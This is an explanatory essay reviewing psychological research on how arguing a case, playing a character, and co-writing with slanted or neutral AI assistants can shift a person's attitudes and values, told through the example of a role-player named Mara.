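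If people change because they find reasons, those who produce more reasons should change more, but some results fit this account poorly. The $20 students talked up the boring tasks at least as well as the $1 students did and ended up liking them less. In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, people spent between 36 and 255 seconds explaining their answers, and among those who accepted a false answer, the ones who talked longer did not shift noticeably further. Neither result rules out the account, since one convincing argument could matter more than a long, weak explanation. But the researchers did not measure how convincing people found their own arguments, which the account depends on.

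### Why one's own arguments might count for more

Reading a good case for closing the port would also give Mara new reasons, but Greenwald listed two ideas about why reasons she came up with herself might work better. People may trust an argument more when they think it came from them, and they can tailor their own arguments to what they already believe. Mara knows which worries about housing she finds reasonable, while someone writing a pamphlet would have to guess.

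In *Counter-Attitudinal Advocacy*, Miller and Wozniak (2001) compared the two kinds of reasons with 60 psychology students in Nebraska. The students heard a lecture and a tape arguing that subliminal messages, which are too brief or faint to notice, don't influence people. Then they wrote for 30 minutes. Some gave the arguments they found most convincing, whether from the lecture, the tape or their own thinking. Others outlined the arguments they had heard. A control group wrote about extrasensory perception.

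| Group | Belief that subliminal messages sell products, straight afterwards (1 to 6) | The same, nine weeks later | Interest in buying subliminal self-help tapes (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the arguments they found convincing | 1.79 | 2.24 | 1.87 |
| Outlined the arguments they had heard | 2.65 | 3.29 | 2.71 |
| Wrote about something else | 2.95 | 3.20 | 3.67 |

The outliners wrote slightly more words, so effort alone doesn't explain the result. The question about tapes came six weeks after the essay, in what looked like a marketing survey from the campus bookstore. Few students would have connected it with their essay, so a demand effect is unlikely on that measure.

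The groups were tiny, though, and students in the first group didn't have to invent arguments. They could take every argument from the lecture, provided they chose the ones that persuaded them, so the benefit may have come from judging and selecting. That would be relevant to Mara, who reads the chatbot's suggestions for Oskar and picks the ones she likes, although she is presumably picking what suits Oskar and not what convinces her. Little's dissertation is also evidence against a benefit from improvising, since people who improvised a case generally changed no more than people who read one.

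### Adjusting the message to the listener

People also adjust what they say to suit their listener, and may come to believe the adjusted version. E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes reported this in 1978 under the name "saying is believing". Participants read an ambiguous description of a man, then described him to someone they thought either liked or disliked him. They slanted their descriptions to suit the listener. Later, their own memory of the man and their liking for him had shifted in the same direction.

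Earlier studies had suggested that just expecting an audience might be enough. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) describe a 1958 study in which people read arguments for and against lowering the voting age, expecting to use them in a speech for a contest. The contest's sponsor was a group that either supported or opposed the change. A week later, people remembered the arguments on the sponsor's side better.

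According to Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), the effect Higgins and Rholes found disappeared when participants expected to send a message but never produced it, whereas in Greenwald's experiment expecting to write was enough. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments measured different things. Preparing for a debate can make people fairer to the other side's arguments before they write anything, but a slanted description of a person can hardly replace a participant's memory of that person if the participant never composed it.

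Most explanations of the 1978 result concern how people process information before or while they write. Echterhoff and colleagues propose a social explanation that emphasises the relationship between speaker and audience. If they are right, it matters whether Mara treats the chatbot as someone whose view of the world counts. These experiments mostly concern memory and impressions of an individual, so they are weaker evidence about political attitudes than the essay experiments.

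### What each explanation predicts for Mara

The explanations make different predictions about the features that set Mara's story apart from a debate.

She knows that Oskar is fictional, which gives her an excellent excuse for his speeches and should reduce dissonance. The fiction also explains her behaviour, so she has little reason to infer that she agrees with him. Knowing that he is fictional should also stop her from mistaking his opinions for her own past answers. But she still has to find reasons for closing the port, and that search should influence her almost as much in fiction as in a debate.

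Because she chose the part freely, dissonance and self-perception both predict a larger shift. The other explanations give no particular reason to expect one. The fee experiment counts against dissonance and self-perception on this point, although choosing a character for fun differs from agreeing to help a university committee.

Mara is talking to a chatbot, whereas the students who praised the boring tasks thought they were misleading a real person, and the fee essays were supposedly going to a real committee. Her speeches don't deceive anyone or close any ports, so she has less to feel uncomfortable about. Self-perception should have a slightly stronger effect, because people discount things they said to please somebody, and she has nobody to please. Audience tuning should have a weaker effect unless she treats the chatbot as having opinions worth matching.

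If her views on refugees were weak, dissonance would predict a smaller shift, because she would be contradicting herself less. Every other explanation predicts a larger one. She would rely more on her behaviour to infer what she thinks, have fewer ready answers to Oskar's arguments, and have a vaguer impression of refugees for her audience to influence. She would also be less likely to notice if she misremembered her old opinion. An experiment comparing people with weak and strong views could therefore help distinguish dissonance from the other explanations.

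Finally, the chatbot wrote some of Oskar's reasons. Miller and Wozniak cite a 1986 study in which writing as a group reduced dissonance, apparently because the members shared the responsibility, and writing with a chatbot could have a similar effect. The lines the chatbot wrote also reveal less about Mara, involve less searching on her part and don't count as a message she produced. The exception is false belief, which could grow stronger if she later remembered the chatbot's reasons as her own. These predictions cover only the effect of speaking for Oskar.

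The table shows predictions, not findings. Each entry gives the expected change in Mara's shift towards Oskar's view if only that explanation applied.

| Feature of Mara's case | Dissonance | Self-perception | Search for reasons | Audience tuning | False belief about earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows it is fiction | Weaker | Weaker | Little change | Weaker | Much weaker |
| She chose the part freely | Stronger | Stronger | Little change | Little change | Little change |
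| The audience is a machine | Weaker | Slightly stronger | Little change | Weaker, unless she cares what it "thinks" | Little change |
| Her prior views are weak | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| The AI wrote the reasons | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Stronger, if she takes them for her own |

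## Does playing a character have the same effect as arguing a case?

No, playing a character can change someone's mind more than arguing a bare position does, or much less, and much depends on whether the player finds the character's reasons acceptable. The evidence is less direct than it is for essays and debates, because in many of the experiments people only read about a character or wrote about one for a few minutes.

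### What a character adds to a position

A debater assigned to argue for closing a port has a single sentence to defend. Mara's character, Oskar, has a past, fears what a siege will do to the town, and wants its people to survive the winter, and things happen to him. This gives Mara more to absorb than the debater has, but she can also attribute anything Oskar says to the character rather than to herself.

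People can relate to a character in two ways. In perspective-taking, they remain themselves and work out what the character must think or feel, often by starting from what they would feel in the same situation. Kaufman and Libby, in *Changing Beliefs and Behavior Through Experience-Taking* (2012), describe experience-taking, a strong form of identification in which people forget who they are for a while and go through the story as the character.

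Playing Oskar could change Mara in several ways. She might come to share his opinion of refugee admissions, to see herself as stern and practical like him, or just to feel warmer towards harbourmasters. Only the first is a change in her attitude to admissions, and many of the experiments measure one of the others.

### Smokers who played cancer patients

Some smokers quit after meeting a person with lung cancer, apparently because they realise that they could get it too. Irving Janis, who had compared speakers with listeners in 1954, worked with Leon Mann in 1965 to test whether acting could have the same effect.

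The participants were 26 women aged 18 to 23, who supposedly did not know the study was about giving up smoking. Fourteen of them played a patient who learns she has lung cancer. Each talked to herself in the waiting room, heard the diagnosis, talked to herself again while the doctor telephoned for a hospital bed, and then discussed the arrangements with him. The other women listened to a recording of a session.

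*A Critical Review and Evaluation of Smoking Control Methods* (1969), by Jerome Schwartz, reports that the players cut down by 10.5 cigarettes a day and the listeners by 4.8. Schwartz left the experiment out of his comparison of 62 studies because Janis and Mann had not said how many women stopped altogether. The difference matters because one researcher he cites found that half of the people who only cut down relapsed within three months, compared with 9% of those who stopped. Mann and Janis contacted the women again and reported in 1968 that, after 18 months, the players had still cut down more than the listeners.

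Takahasi (1977), in *The Effect of Empathic Contact in Emotional Role-Playing*, used much the same procedure with 30 female students in Japan who smoked. An experimenter played the doctor from a standard script, with props, and the women who played the patient improvised. The women who played the patient changed their attitudes and their smoking more than those who watched on video, and their changes lasted. The viewers changed little, and ten days later they had moved in the wrong direction.

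In two small experiments in two countries, playing the patient had a greater effect than watching or hearing one. Both experiments are subject to demand effects, because a woman who has just acted out her own diagnosis knows what the experimenter hopes to hear about her smoking, and the cigarette counts were presumably self-reported.

The patient also has no case to argue, so looking for reasons can't explain much of the effect. Many of the American women probably already knew that smoking was dangerous, since the US Surgeon General had issued a famous report on it in 1964. The role seems to have made a known danger feel personal, much as co-writing did for Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants, whose sense of risk changed more than their support for science funding. If an epidemic reached Oskar's town, Mara might worry more about epidemics without changing her mind about admissions.

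An older experiment is closer to Mara's subject. In 1957, Frances Culbertson had some people act out a planning discussion about how to reduce tension as Black families moved into a white neighbourhood, while others watched. Seven to ten days later, the players had become more favourable to integrated housing than the observers had, and also more favourable to Black people in general.

As in the 1954 experiment, both groups had heard the same things. But each of the three roles proposed a different way of making integration work, and none opposed it. The players therefore spent the session working on how to integrate, taking for granted that integration was desirable. A role can lead a player to take something for granted more easily than a debating position can, because a role gives the player a task. If Mara has to decide how many guards the harbour needs, she works from Oskar's assumptions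 without arguing for them.

### Workers who became foremen and stewards

The people in these experiments played a part for about an hour, but Seymour Lieberman studied people who took on a real role and kept it for months. In a study published in 1956, he surveyed 2,354 workers at a home appliance factory about their attitudes to management and the union. Management later promoted 23 of them to foreman, and their workmates elected 35 others as union stewards. Fifteen months after the first survey, Lieberman questioned these people again, along with similar workers who had stayed in their old jobs.

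The future foremen had not been noticeably keener on management to begin with, nor the future stewards on the union. After taking up their posts, the foremen became more favourable to management and the stewards to the union. Foremen who were later demoted tended to return to the opinions they had held as workers, while those who stayed in the post kept their new opinions or moved further.

The posts were not assigned at random, and the people who got them were younger and more interested in high-status jobs than the rest. Ambition could explain why new foremen came to think better of management. It explains the reversal less well, although foremen who had just lost their promotion also had reason to think badly of the people who demoted them.

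The bigger difficulty in applying this to Mara is that a foreman's job changes nearly everything around him. He has different colleagues, hears different complaints, answers to different people and gains if management does well. Mara gets none of this from Oskar. The reversal suggests that the job sustained the new opinions, so a fictional role may have little effect on a player's attitudes after the story ends. But somebody who plays the same character every night for a year, among other players who treat her as that character, is in a situation a little closer to the foreman's.

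### Writing a day in another person's life

In *Perspective-taking*, Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000) had some people write about a day in another person's life as if they were that person, and told others to suppress their stereotypes. The perspective-takers stereotyped less, on tasks measuring both conscious and unconscious bias. In a second experiment, the perspective-takers' views of themselves also came to overlap more with their views of the other person's group.

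Later researchers extended the method to race. Kellogg School of Management (2011) describes five experiments on taking the perspective of someone of another race. One task was to write an essay about a day in the life of a young Black man. These experiments support the original idea but don't replicate it exactly, because they tested a new group and new outcomes. The benefit may not extend to other groups. In another set of experiments, people who took the perspective of a homeless man became more willing to meet another homeless man, but no more willing to meet a man of African descent.

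Thinking better of a group is different from agreeing with one of its members, and perspective-taking does not always improve people's opinion of the group. In *Perspective Taking and Stereotyping*, Skorinko showed people an elderly man after bringing stereotypes of old age to mind for some of them. Among those people, the ones who took his perspective stereotyped him more. People who imagine a stranger have to fill in missing details, and they seem to use whatever is already on their minds.

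Players may also take on some traits of the character they imagine. In the experiments reported in *Perspective Takers Behave More Stereotypically*, people who took a professor's perspective did better on an analytical task, while people who took a cheerleader's did worse. The effect was associated with seeing the stereotype as part of themselves, and liking the professor or the cheerleader did not explain it.

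None of these experiments tests whether people pick up an opinion they find objectionable. Laurent tested this in *Perspective Taking, Stereotyping, Prejudice, and Behavioral Explanations* (2010), in three studies with about a hundred participants each. In the first, some people took the perspective of a racist man while writing about his day. Others wrote about his day without taking his perspective, or wrote about their own day. In the second, the character was a likeable woman with subtly racist attitudes. Taking the character's perspective did not make people more racist on average in either of these studies.

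In the third study, Laurent used the man from the first study again but added background explaining how he had come to hold his views. People who were both given this background and told to take his perspective scored higher on open racism. The increase was associated with feeling merged with the man, and again, liking him did not account for it.

This result is worrying for fiction, because giving characters reasons is a large part of writing it. A good novelist would explain Oskar's hostility, and Mara probably will too. Still, the result comes from one study of 101 people in a dissertation that reports many outcomes. Laurent also found that people who were strongly motivated to avoid prejudice sometimes ended up showing more of it. That finding looks too unstable to rely on, because it appeared on a different measure, and with a different kind of motivation, in each of the first two studies.

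### Losing oneself in a story

Kaufman and Libby gave students a short story, without telling them to imagine being someone else, and then asked how far they had shared the character's thoughts and feelings. Their main idea was that people who are focused on their own identity will find it harder to take on someone else's.

In one experiment, 53 students read about a first-year student at a party who hides in a quiet corner and slips away early. Half of them first read that the researchers had no interest in them as individuals and would know them only by a code number. These students merged more with the character than the others did, and afterwards rated themselves as more introverted, at 5.87 on a 9-point scale compared with 4.91 for the others.

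In the next experiment, 123 students sat facing either a mirror or the back of one, and read about the shy partygoer, an outgoing one, or someone whose story had nothing to do with shyness. The table shows how introverted they then rated themselves.

| Story | Facing the back of the mirror | Facing their reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted character | 4.70 | 3.44 |
| Extroverted character | 2.93 | 3.66 |
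| Neither | 3.03 | 2.77 |

Among students who couldn't see themselves, those who read about the introvert rated themselves 1.77 points more introverted than those who read about the extrovert. This difference, about 1.8 SD, is implausibly large for a change in personality caused by four pages of fiction. More likely, the students were still thinking about the party they had read about when they answered questions about parties and strangers. Nearly all of the difference came from the introverted story, because the extroverted one had almost no effect compared with the neutral one. With about 20 students in each cell of the table, some of this pattern could be due to chance.

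A third experiment examined whether a story affected voting. In the week before Ohio's 2008 presidential primary, 82 registered student voters read about a man who struggles through rain, car trouble and a long queue to vote. Either the man or a narrator told the story, and the man attended either the readers' own university or another one nearby. A week later, the students reported whether they had voted.

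| Version of the story | Reported voting |
|---|---|
| First person, own university | 65% |
| First person, other university | 29% |
| Third person, own university | 25% |
| Third person, other university | 43% |

If the four groups were about the same size, the gap between the first version and the average of the others could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to more than 50 percentage points. Right after reading, the groups had not differed reliably in how likely they said they were to vote. The third-person story about a stranger from another university came second, though it should have been the least involving. Most registered voters also approve of voting already, so the story may have prompted them to act on an attitude they held, and the experiment does not show that a character can persuade people to give up an attitude.

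The last two experiments did measure attitudes. In one, 78 straight male students read one of three versions of a story about a day in the life of a student called John. In the first version, John gets a phone call from his boyfriend near the beginning. In the other two, the call comes about two thirds of the way through, from either his boyfriend or his girlfriend. Students who learned late that John was gay merged with him as readily as those who thought he was straight. Afterwards they were more favourable to gay men than students who had learned it at the start, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes measured a month earlier. The other experiment delayed revealing a character's race and had a similar result.

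Narrative transportation could explain all this. *Does the Story Matter?* describes Slater and Rouner's theory that people can't be fully absorbed in a story while thinking up objections to it. Slater and Rouner had found that stories persuaded people better than factual arguments did, particularly people who disagreed at first.

Kaufman and Libby's results complicate this, because the mirror reduced merging but left absorption and memory for the story unchanged, and merging and absorption were hardly correlated (r = 0.14). Answers to their absorption questions were not very consistent with each other, which tends to hide real correlations, so the two may be more closely related than they appear. But the distinction is sensible, since a reader can be absorbed in *Macbeth* without feeling like Macbeth.

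Kaufman and Libby's participants were readers, whereas Mara writes her character's lines. Writing them might bring her closer to Oskar, since she has to decide what he would say. It might equally keep her at a distance, because an author choosing between two endings for a scene is looking at the character from outside. Kaufman and Libby's paper has no comparison that shows which effect is more likely.

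### When imagining an opponent backfires

Arguing the other side of an issue changes people's minds less when they also take another person's perspective, according to three preregistered experiments with 2,734 people in total that Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker reported in *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* (2019). The combination might be expected to work better than either method alone, because arguing the other side changes minds a little and taking another person's perspective makes people more sympathetic.

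In the first experiment, 484 users of the discussion site Reddit rated their support for universal health care from 0 to 100. The researchers then told them they would debate the issue with a 22-year-old white man from Ohio, an invented opponent whose politics and opinion on health care were the opposite of theirs. Everyone came up with arguments for the view they opposed, but half first pictured the man's life, experiences and feelings. Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone’s Mind* (2019) reports that people who only argued moved 1.52 points towards the other side, while people who had pictured the man moved 0.39.

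Both shifts are tiny, but the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 998 people from a different online pool. The third experiment, which dropped the supposed debate, produced a larger difference. It concerned universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. People who only argued moved 5.51 points, while those who argued from the perspective of someone with opposite politics moved 1.72.

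Everyone in these experiments argued for the other side, so we can't tell how much of the 5.51-point shift came from arguing. Some of it could be the ordinary drift of extreme answers towards the middle. The difference of nearly 4 points between the groups is more reliable. Tormala explains in *Why Putting Yourself in Their Shoes Might Backfire* (Waikar, 2019) that picturing an opponent undid the benefit of arguing but did not drive the two sides further apart, so the difference does not mean that the exercise made people more hostile.

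The researchers' explanation is that people who first imagine themselves as an opponent write arguments that appeal to the opponent's values and not to their own. A left-wing supporter of public health care who has to argue against it will look for objections she can accept, perhaps that a badly run public system would fail the poorest patients. If she first imagines herself as a conservative, she is more likely to write about personal responsibility and the size of the state. These may be good arguments that a conservative might well make. Catapano says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* that people were quite good at the task and did not sabotage it.

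People who had pictured the man said the arguments fitted their own values less well, as this account predicts. But the difference was small (3.27 compared with 3.53 on a 7-point scale), and because people gave these ratings afterwards, the lower ratings could just as easily be a result of being unpersuaded as a cause of it.

The basic-income experiment included a better test, in which a third group argued from the perspective of someone who shared their politics but disagreed with them about this one policy. The backfire disappeared, and this group moved further than the people who had argued without imagining anyone. The researchers had not expected such a strong effect. Rucker suggests that people dislike disagreeing with their own political side and adjust their opinion to fit in. If so, part of the effect comes from learning that someone like oneself can hold the view, and that part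 has little to do with the arguments.

These experiments deserve more weight than the other evidence on playing characters because they were large and preregistered, and the researchers replicated their main result. They also count against the prediction that looking for reasons would influence Mara almost as much in fiction as in a debate. A player tries to work out what the character would say, while a debater looks for reasons to support a position.

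However, the man from Ohio was barely a character. People knew his age, sex, race, state and politics, and had a few minutes to invent the rest, so they probably relied on a stereotype of the other side. Mara invented Oskar, has spent three weeks with him, and may have given him motives she respects. In Laurent's study too, the same man influenced people only once they knew how he had come to think as he did. The two sets of experiments used different measures, but their results are reasonably consistent if people easily dismiss an opponent until they understand his reasons from his point of view.

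### Games, acting and therapy

Video game players also tend to behave as their characters would, which *Does the Story Matter?* calls the mimesis effect in its review of earlier work. People who play a hero are more helpful in the game world, and people who play a villain are more antisocial there. But this happens inside the game, where the point is to act in character, so it is weak evidence of what players think afterwards.

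Even a character's body can affect how the player behaves. Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson reported in 2007 that people who controlled a taller figure in virtual reality bargained harder than people who controlled a shorter one. The experiment involved no argument or story. It illustrates that a role can guide behaviour by suggesting how such a person would act, but it is not evidence that anyone's opinions changed.

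According to the same review, players can feel for a character regardless of his morals, and the more absorbed they are, the more strongly they feel about whether their actions in the game are right or wrong. This could make them less likely to adopt the character's views. If Mara has Oskar turn away a ship and then has to describe the faces at the rail, she may finish the scene even more certain that he is wrong.

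Live role-players, who act out their characters in person, use the word "bleed" for feelings that pass between player and character in either direction. Someone who has had a bad week may play an angrier character, and a character's grief may stay with the player after the game. But a player's report of bleed can't show that an opinion changed.

Stage actors face a similar risk, but they usually speak lines that somebody else wrote. Mara is closer to a live role-player, who improvises. If King and Janis were right about improvising, a live role-player should be more affected than an actor with the same part, other things being equal.

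Psychotherapists use role-play because they want its effects to carry over into patients' lives. Patients try out another identity or rehearse behavior they would like to adopt. *Role-playing interventions in adult psychotherapy* (2026), a systematic review, attributes the benefit to acting combined with reflecting on what happened. Patients have asked for help and hope to change, so their progress is poor evidence about unwanted influence. But the emphasis on reflection suggests that therapists do not expect playing a part to change patients on its own.

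### Which characters are easiest to take on

The best evidence is that playing a character persuades players more when the character's reasons fit their own values. Catapano and colleagues tested this directly by changing the imagined person's politics, which turned a role that weakened self-persuasion into one that strengthened it. It also helps if the character has understandable reasons at all, but the only evidence for this is one small study by Laurent.

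Resemblance also seems to matter. Kaufman and Libby's readers merged most with a first-person narrator from their own university, and with a gay character they got to know before learning that he was gay. They merged more with the outgoing partygoer than with the shy one, perhaps because more people would like to be him. Readers who were thinking about themselves merged less. These findings come from short stories and fairly small groups of students, so the direction of the effects is more believable than their size.

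Playing a character who already agrees with the player can also change the player's attitudes. Alvar Elbing reported in 1967 that people who played a role that matched their own attitudes tended to become more extreme, while people who played the opposite role moved towards the middle.

What happens to the character may also matter. In a 1957 experiment by W. A. Scott, 72 students debated against their own opinions, and half of them won by votes that Scott had fixed in advance. The winners moved towards the side they had argued, but the losers did not change significantly. The students were not playing characters, so applying the result to fiction is a guess. But Oskar may influence Mara more if the council keeps cheering his speeches than if it throws him out of office.

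So Mara is more likely to drift towards Oskar's view if he is a decent man who cares about the same people she does, and turns the ships away because the town has one doctor left and the children on the quay are already ill. If he hates foreigners, she can voice him for three weeks and feel only glad that she isn't him.

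## What changes when an AI supplies some of the words and ideas?

Writing with an AI that favors one side of an issue can move the writer's opinion towards that side, apparently even when the writer uses none of the AI's words. Mara used some of the chatbot's lines for Oskar and rejected others, and either set of lines could have affected her.

### Suggestions that lean one way

Earlier work had found that slanted writing suggestions could change what people wrote in film and restaurant reviews. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether such suggestions could also change writers' opinions on a public issue. They had 1,506 Americans write at least five sentences in reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest used an editor in which OpenAI's language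 model GPT-3 suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. Writers could accept the suggestion word by word with the Tab key, request another or keep typing. Half of those using the editor got suggestions that praised social media, and the other half got suggestions that criticised it.

The researchers had some trouble keeping GPT-3's suggestions on the intended side. When the only hidden instruction was at the top of the text, GPT-3 produced suggestions that agreed with writers who argued strongly for the opposite view. The researchers then inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, and 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side. An assistant without such instructions may therefore tend to build on whatever the writer has already written, which in Mara's case would be Oskar's argument.

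Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue the assistant's side in any given sentence. In a later survey, 35% of unaided writers said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant made favorable suggestions about it (d = 0.22). Critical suggestions shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction (d = 0.19). The effect on the posts themselves was about 0.5 SD, more than twice the effect on survey answers.

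Some of the shift in the posts came from people who wanted to finish quickly. The fastest writers, who took less than 160 seconds, leaned furthest towards the assistant's side. But people who took four to six minutes also leaned that way, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the assistant's suggestions.

The researchers didn't ask people's opinions before the task, because people might then have felt bound to repeat them. They asked at the end what each person had thought beforehand, and the answers differed slightly depending on which assistant the person had used (0.14 SD). The researchers had assigned the assistants at random, so the groups' earlier opinions should have been similar on average. Some people may therefore have misremembered their old view as closer to their new one, as Strandberg and colleagues' participants did.

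Jakesch and colleagues considered three explanations. The suggestions may have given people new arguments, people may have gone along with an assistant they took for an expert, or the suggestions may have changed what people did by making them stop to consider one side and then write some of it down. The researchers doubted that new arguments explained everything, because the posts favored one side from the first sentence onwards and most people hadn't noticed that the suggestions were slanted. Neither reason is very strong, because a suggestion could appear before anyone had finished a first sentence, and a person can pick up an argument without noticing that it is one-sided. The experiment could not settle the matter, because the unaided writers never saw the arguments.

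### The same arguments as a list

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Bhat and three others (*Science Advances*, March 2026), added a comparison missing from earlier studies. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people in the first of the study's two preregistered experiments wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another wrote with suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long, that favoured the tests. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments for testing and then wrote without suggestions.

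Everyone then gave their opinion on testing and answered unrelated questions meant to hide the study's purpose. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the scale ran from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure". People who had written with the suggestions ended nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than people who had written alone, which is about a quarter of the distance from "not sure" to "yes". If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1 to 1.3 points, as they often do on five-point scales, the effect would be around 0.4 standard deviations, roughly twice what Jakesch and colleagues found.

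The suggestions also changed people's attitudes more than the list did. Both groups saw the AI's arguments for testing and wrote an essay, so the larger change can't come just from learning that such arguments exist. It must have something to do with how people encountered them.

The researchers concluded that part of the influence came from people working the AI's viewpoint into their own writing. That is plausible, but the comparison does not quite show it, because writers may simply have paid more attention to the suggestions than to the list. They read the list once, before they started, and could skim it. Each suggestion appeared when the writer paused, perhaps stuck for something to say, and it continued the sentence already on the screen. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, said only that the added information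 did not fully explain the effect. The experiment better supports this more modest claim.

In addition, every group that argued for testing had some help, so the experiment can't show whether Mara's own sentences affect her more or less than the ones she accepts from the chatbot.

### People who accepted nothing

About 30% of the people who got suggestions in the first experiment accepted none of them, yet their opinions also moved towards the AI's side. Self-persuasion doesn't easily explain this, because people who kept the AI's words out of their essays should have been largely unaffected.

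A writer who rejects an AI's sentence may still be influenced by its idea. She might read that tests give poor students a chance to prove themselves, ignore the suggestion, and make the same point a minute later in her own words. Another writer might fill her essay with replies to the AI's points and never make her own. This is plausible because writers Bhat interviewed said that reading and judging suggestions left them less room for their own ideas. If so, the people who accepted no suggestions could still have persuaded themselves by writing an essay that the AI had helped to shape.

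People chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none are not a random sample, but that selection probably doesn't explain their shift. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same happened here, opponents of testing were overrepresented among those who accepted none, which should have made that group look less favourable to testing than the people who wrote alone.

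Scoring the essays, as Jakesch and colleagues did with the posts in their experiment, would help to settle this. If people who accepted no suggestions still wrote essays that leaned towards testing, their own writing might have persuaded them. If only their opinions leaned that way, reading the suggestions was probably enough. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that exposure alone may be enough and that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. She named cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning among the possible mechanisms.

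Of these explanations, dissonance looks the least likely. Most participants didn't think the assistant had influenced them, and people who don't notice that they have written against their own view won't feel uncomfortable about it. Self-perception fits better, at least for people who used the AI's words and had no firm opinion on testing.

### Why warnings did not help

The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who gave their opinions weeks before they wrote anything, so the researchers didn't have to rely on their memory of what they had thought. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. When one person typed "In my view", GPT-4 suggested continuing that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on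 cruel and unusual punishment.

People who wrote with the suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's side, while people who wrote alone did not. This happened across several issues, which matters because the debating competitions showed how much the effect of an assigned side can depend on the topic. It is also less likely, then, that people's minds were unusually easy to change on standardised testing.

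Few people seemed to notice the assistant's slant or its influence on them. Science News reports that about three quarters of those who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most rejected the idea that the assistant had affected their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, 30% of people who didn't share the assistant's opinion noticed that it was one-sided, compared with only 10% of those who did.

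The researchers expected that telling people about the bias would protect them. They warned some participants before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither made a detectable difference.

The warnings may have been too general to use. Someone who knows that the suggestions favor one side, but finds each of them sensible, can't tell which ones to discount. People who got the later warning had also already finished their essays, and may have come to see the arguments in them as their own. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each slanted suggestion. Some warnings do help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made its arguments less effective. But a general notice that the chatbot may be biased would probably do little for Mara.

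The researchers measured opinions only shortly after the writing. These experiments don't show whether the half-point change lasts a month or grows when someone writes with the same slanted assistant every day.

### A chatbot without a side

The writing assistants in these experiments were slanted on purpose. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai instead told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to act as a "thinking partner" that helped people reason without recommending anything or promoting any value. The researchers measured values rather than attitudes.

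In each of three rounds, the 200 participants, all American adults, read a real dilemma from someone seeking advice online, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in part of a values questionnaire. In all three dilemmas, a person's own plans conflicted with obligations to others. One came from an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship who wanted to be a personal trainer, while his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation.

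Only the second round involved an AI. Fifty people talked with each of the three chatbots for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The remaining 50 used the same screen to read a fixed AI-generated text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

The questionnaire comes from Schwartz, whose theory of values Mara's case has already drawn on. It contains short descriptions of 57 people and what matters to them, and respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). An invented example would be "It is important to this person to be more successful than others." The descriptions cover 19 values, because Schwartz later divided his original ten more finely, and the values fall into four groups:

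- **Openness to change** covers independence and new experiences.
- **Self-enhancement** covers achievement and power.
- **Conservation** covers security, tradition and conformity.
- **Self-transcendence** covers concern for other people, near and far.

The first two groups make up what Schwartz calls personal focus, and the other two make up social focus. Rahman and colleagues split the questionnaire into three parts, one for each round, so that nobody rated the same description twice. From each part they calculated

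(4 × O + 3 × E) / 7 − (5 × C + 5 × T) / 10

where O, E, C and T are a person's average ratings for the four groups, in the order listed above. The weights are the number of descriptions for each group. Take someone with averages of 4.5, 3.1, 4.0 and 4.8. Her personal focus is 3.9 and her social focus is 4.4, so her score is −0.5. If her rating for self-enhancement then rises from 3.1 to 3.8, her score becomes −0.2. If she rates everything half a point higher, the score stays the same. That is how it should be, since the theory is about which values people put first.

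In the first round, all the groups averaged slightly below zero, on the social side. After the conversations, those who had talked with a chatbot moved to the personal side. Compared with those who had read the fixed text, the shift was 0.51 SD for ChatGPT, 0.46 SD for Claude and 0.37 SD for Gemini. The differences between the chatbots could easily be due to chance. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, and participants rated concern for others about as highly as before.

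By the end of the next dilemma, which took about six minutes, the groups no longer differed detectably. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small remaining shift, but most of the original shift had clearly gone. If a value is something a person ranks across situations, this is weak evidence that anyone's values changed. More likely, the conversation brought ambition to mind while people were thinking about one particular problem. Values can shift for longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv in which a single 30-minute exercise still had detectable effects four weeks later, although that exercise was designed to change a value.

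Even a short-lived shift could matter if someone makes a decision while it lasts. A person who asks a chatbot about a job offer and accepts it ten minutes later has decided while the effect was strongest. But the researchers didn't score which course of action people recommended, so it is unclear whether the shift changed their advice.

They suspect that the chatbots pass on a preference for individual ambition that other researchers have found in the output of commercial models. The dilemmas themselves may offer a more ordinary explanation. In each one, somebody wanted to do something and other people stood in the way, so a helpful partner would naturally ask what that person wanted. Analyzing which considerations each chatbot emphasized could help distinguish between the two explanations.

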